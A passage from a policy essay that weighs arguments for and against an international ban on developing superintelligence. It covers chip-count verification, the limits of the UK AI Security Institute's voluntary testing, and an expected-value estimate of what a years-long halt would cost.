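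Dean Ball, who helped to write Trump's AI Action Plan, feared the power that any such body would hold. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse a system that centralises computing and tracks researchers. They propose safeguards such as narrow legal powers and transparency, and argue that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That argument works well against an unregulated race, but less well against strict licensing. The United States and China would also be the first members of the council in charge. Each would have strong reasons to watch the other's data centres, but little reason to object if the other used its new powers against its own citizens.

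None of this shows that verification is impossible, and officials have not explained why they think it is. A trial would be more informative than further argument. Two governments could try counting each other's chips at a few sites before either agreed to halt anything, much as the MIRI plan starts with transparency measures.

### Are testing and existing powers enough?

Some governments argued that existing rules and powers were enough, so neither a national ban nor a treaty was necessary. British ministers used this argument for years, and Trump made a version of it by pointing to his own power over AI companies. A European Commission official said that the EU's cybersecurity framework was "designed to be future-proof", according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. She was speaking about cyberattacks, and some members of the Parliament doubted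 her claim even there.

Narayan made the most thoughtful case in his October speech. He said Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, which at first had four inspectors for thousands of mills. He concluded that governments need expert institutions as well as laws, and praised the AI Security Institute as an example. A ban would indeed be of little use if nobody in government understood it well enough to enforce it.

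But the comparison supports his critics at least as much. The factory inspectors had a law to enforce and could enter a mill without the owner's consent. The institute tests only what companies agree to show it, and Browne concludes that it "cannot defend us" against a superintelligent system. Existing regulators do not make up for this, since by Narayan's own account they do most of their checks after release.

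In December Reynolds said that making pre-release tests compulsory would be counter-productive, although the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had just called for such testing to become the norm. Constantin also reports that two OpenAI tools had broken the institute's hardest hacking test within five hours. The institute had done its job by finding this out, but it had no power to act on it.

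The government is no longer fully committed to this argument. In September, Narayan said that testing was not enough and wrote in a letter to Liam Byrne that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). The argument would hold if tests reliably revealed a dangerous ability before a model could use it, and if a company whose model failed had to stop. The institute's directors have already cast doubt on whether current safety techniques would work on much more capable systems. Ministers could settle the second condition by saying what they would do if a company refused to stop.

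### What would a ban cost?

Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, said in June 2026 that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). The following month, a British minister told peers that AI could bring "significant advances in science, productivity and living standards", according to Westminster Brief. Both were talking about AI in general. Hunt writes that Britain could regulate only the most powerful models while letting useful applications flourish.

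That understates the drawbacks of a ban. Under the MIRI limits, a hospital could keep its current AI tools and get better narrow ones, but it could not get the next generation of general-purpose models, which might be better at diagnosis or designing drugs. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan gives up beneficial abilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

Officials rarely make the strongest version of this argument, which is that superintelligence itself might cure most diseases, so each year of delay would mean deaths that could have been prevented. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or roughly 0.75%. If superintelligence ended all death on the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, delay would still be worthwhile if each year of it lowered the chance of killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. Scher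 and colleagues say that many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10%. If a halt removed that risk entirely, it could last about 13 years before the expected deaths from delay exceeded the expected number of lives saved. This counts only people alive today, and counting future generations would justify a longer wait. The benefits are a good reason against a ban if the risk is small, or if waiting would do little to reduce it.

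Governments also claim security benefits. Lloyd wanted Britain to lead in AI partly because "it matters who influences and builds the models". This argument makes sense if other countries will build superintelligence anyway, but not if they would all stop.

Reynolds worried more specifically that a country might take a legal step and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". Constantin reports that officials also feared the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American tools if Britain created a new regulator. These are reasonable concerns about compulsory testing, because a foreign company could avoid the tests by not selling in Britain. They apply less to a ban on developing superintelligence, because companies could still sell less capable systems in Britain, although a firm unsure what the law allowed might still stay away.

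Byrne thinks Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The European Union offers some evidence for his view, since it already requires developers to evaluate their most capable models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still do business there. But the EU has more than six times as many people as Britain, and a company might accept rules there that it would reject in a smaller market.
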